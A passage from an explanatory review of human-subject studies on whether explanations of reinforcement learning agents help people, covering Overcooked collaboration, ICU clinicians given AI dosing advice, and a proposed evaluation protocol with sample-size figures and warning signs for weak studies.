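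An earlier and larger experiment found a similar gap. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people to answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question. Seven groups also saw an explanation, such as a decision tree, similar past cases or what would have led to a different answer. An eighth group saw no explanation. Participants then filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how understandable and useful the explanations were.

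The ratings differed significantly. Explanations of what would have changed the answer had the highest average, 177, and tables of probabilities had the lowest, 145. The group without explanations gave an average rating of 158. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right, how long they took, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice.

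Across all participants, those who gave higher ratings also trusted the agent more (a correlation of 0.56) and got slightly more questions right (0.15). These correlations can't show that better explanations led to better answers, because people who found the questions easy may also have found the explanations clear.

The agent gave wrong advice on five of the 14 main questions. Someone who accepted all of its advice would have got nine right without reading any explanations, so the total score is a poor measure of whether people knew when to rely on the agent. Silva and colleagues therefore also looked at how often people accepted right and wrong advice, and found no effect of the explanations on either. They still warn at the end that several kinds of explanation may increase reliance on wrong advice. The warning is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't follow from what people did in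 this experiment.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and no reinforcement learning agent was involved. With about 36 people in each group, a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used a trained agent and drew the explanations from its own decisions. The agent plays Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen. One part of the agent picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. The chosen subtask is easy to turn into a sentence such as "Now I'll pick up an onion". Of the 38 participants, 14 played without explanations, 14 saw the sentences on the screen and 10 heard them. Each person played four 80-second sessions.

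People without explanations scored 125 points on average, and people with them scored 114, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Those with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6, but that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.087). Judging by the averages, they also started lower, so they had more room to improve. Mental workload was about the same whether people read or heard the explanations.

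The one clear result was that people who heard the explanations felt less of a bond with the agent. They rated it at 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.26 for people who read the explanations and 4.65 for people who had none. This remained significant after a correction for testing 13 scales. Fernandes and Sardinha think the cause is that the agent chooses its subtask again at every time step, so it may announce one thing and do another a moment later. Each announcement was true when the agent made it, but people expected the agent to do what it had announced. One participant who had read the explanations noticed the mismatch in the last two sessions and began to pay more attention to the agent's actions than to its announcements.

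That account is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The computer voice also varied with the participant's browser, and an unpleasant voice might have had the same effect. Some people given the written version didn't notice it until the last session, which may be why it did no harm.

The null results are weak evidence that explanations don't help. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, and most participants were experienced gamers who may not have needed to hear what the agent was doing. It also measured scores, workload and opinions, but not whether participants could predict the agent's actions, so the explanations may have helped them understand the agent better without helping them play better.

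### Doctors who receive treatment advice

A clinician needs to know when to follow advice and when to ignore it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, with 86 intensive-care doctors and the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system. The system recommends doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

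Each doctor used a computer to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients. For some patients they saw only the medical details, and for others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the system's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation that listed the most important features. The researchers measured how far each kind of added information moved the doses from those doctors chose without it.

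| Extra information | Average change in fluid, ml per hour | Average change in vasopressor, mcg per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation didn't increase its influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained recommendations any more closely than the others.

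Whether the explanations failed depends on what they were for. An explanation that persuades doctors to follow bad advice is worse than none, and the experiment couldn't separate good influence from bad because nobody knows the best dose for such patients. The explanations were also very simple. Some doctors commented that the listed features made no medical sense, which may have been a sensible reason to ignore the explanations.

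Later experiments included advice that the researchers knew to be unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and had them wear glasses that recorded where they looked. The doctors chose a dose, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation that the researchers had made up, and could then change their minds. Four explanations appeared next to each recommendation, including one that showed differences in Q-values.

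They measured how far the advice moved a doctor with the formula

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chooses 100 ml per hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they followed it completely. A low score is good when the advice is unsafe but may be bad when it is safe, so safe and unsafe cases need separate averages.

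The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a significant difference. Almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation. The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. So the doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but there is no sign that they used the explanations to find out what. Their ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how often they looked at it. Looking is only a rough guide to understanding, though, since people may look longest at what confuses them.

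In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), another simulation with safe and unsafe advice, doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 cases after seeing the recommendation. Doctors whose first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital couldn't use unusual prescribing to identify the doctors most likely to be misled.

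When there is no agreed right answer, researchers can ask experts for one, so that they can tell whether an explanation improves decisions or only changes them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) studied an insulin-dosing system with eight clinicians and compared their doses with those recommended by an expert panel. A clinician's dose counted as agreeing with the panel's if it changed in the same direction and differed by no more than 20%.

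### A short protocol

A team that wants to know whether its explanation works could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what people should be able to do after reading the explanation, such as say which corridor to keep clear.
2. Recruit the people who will have to do it. For the delivery robot, this means caretakers, not students of machine learning.
3. Divide them at random into two groups. Both see the same examples of the agent's behaviour for the same length of time, but only one gets the explanation.
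4. Ask everyone to predict the agent in situations that neither the examples nor the explanation covered. Choose them so that a simple rule, such as "it always goes left", gets only about half of them right.
5. Add a second kind of test, such as picking features or saying what would change the agent's action, to find out why people make the predictions they do.
6. Include cases in which the agent is wrong and cases in which it is right but looks wrong. Score them separately.
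7. Record how confident people are in each answer, and ask for their opinion of the explanation at the end.

For step 4, the designers could tell people that the risk of a fall is 6%, then 8%. A robot trained with a 6% risk would take the short route, and one trained with an 8% risk would take the long route. For step 6, they could say that the floor on the long route is wet. The robot's state doesn't include this, so it will set off as usual, and someone who understands the robot will stop it. The ordinary detour is the opposite case, because it looks like a mistake but people should let the robot carry on.

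The number of participants needed depends on the smallest improvement that would matter. Suppose everyone answers one question, and half the people without an explanation get the prediction right. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a given size at the usual 5% significance level.

| Correct with the explanation | People needed in each group |
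|---|---|
| 90% | 20 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 60% | about 390 |

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of participants needed, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from ten people. A pilot with a handful of participants can still show which questions everybody gets right and which nobody understands.

The following are warning signs in a published study:

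- It reports only what people thought of the explanation.
- It has no group without an explanation, or compares the new explanation with one that nobody would use.
- The explanation contains the answers to the test questions.
- The agent is right every time, so people who trust it blindly get full marks.
- The participants know machine learning, or the researchers excluded a large share of those who found the task difficult.
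- The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, although the real system would have to generate them.
- It measures many things and draws its conclusion from the one that was significant.
- It treats the lack of a significant difference between small groups as proof that the explanations work equally well.
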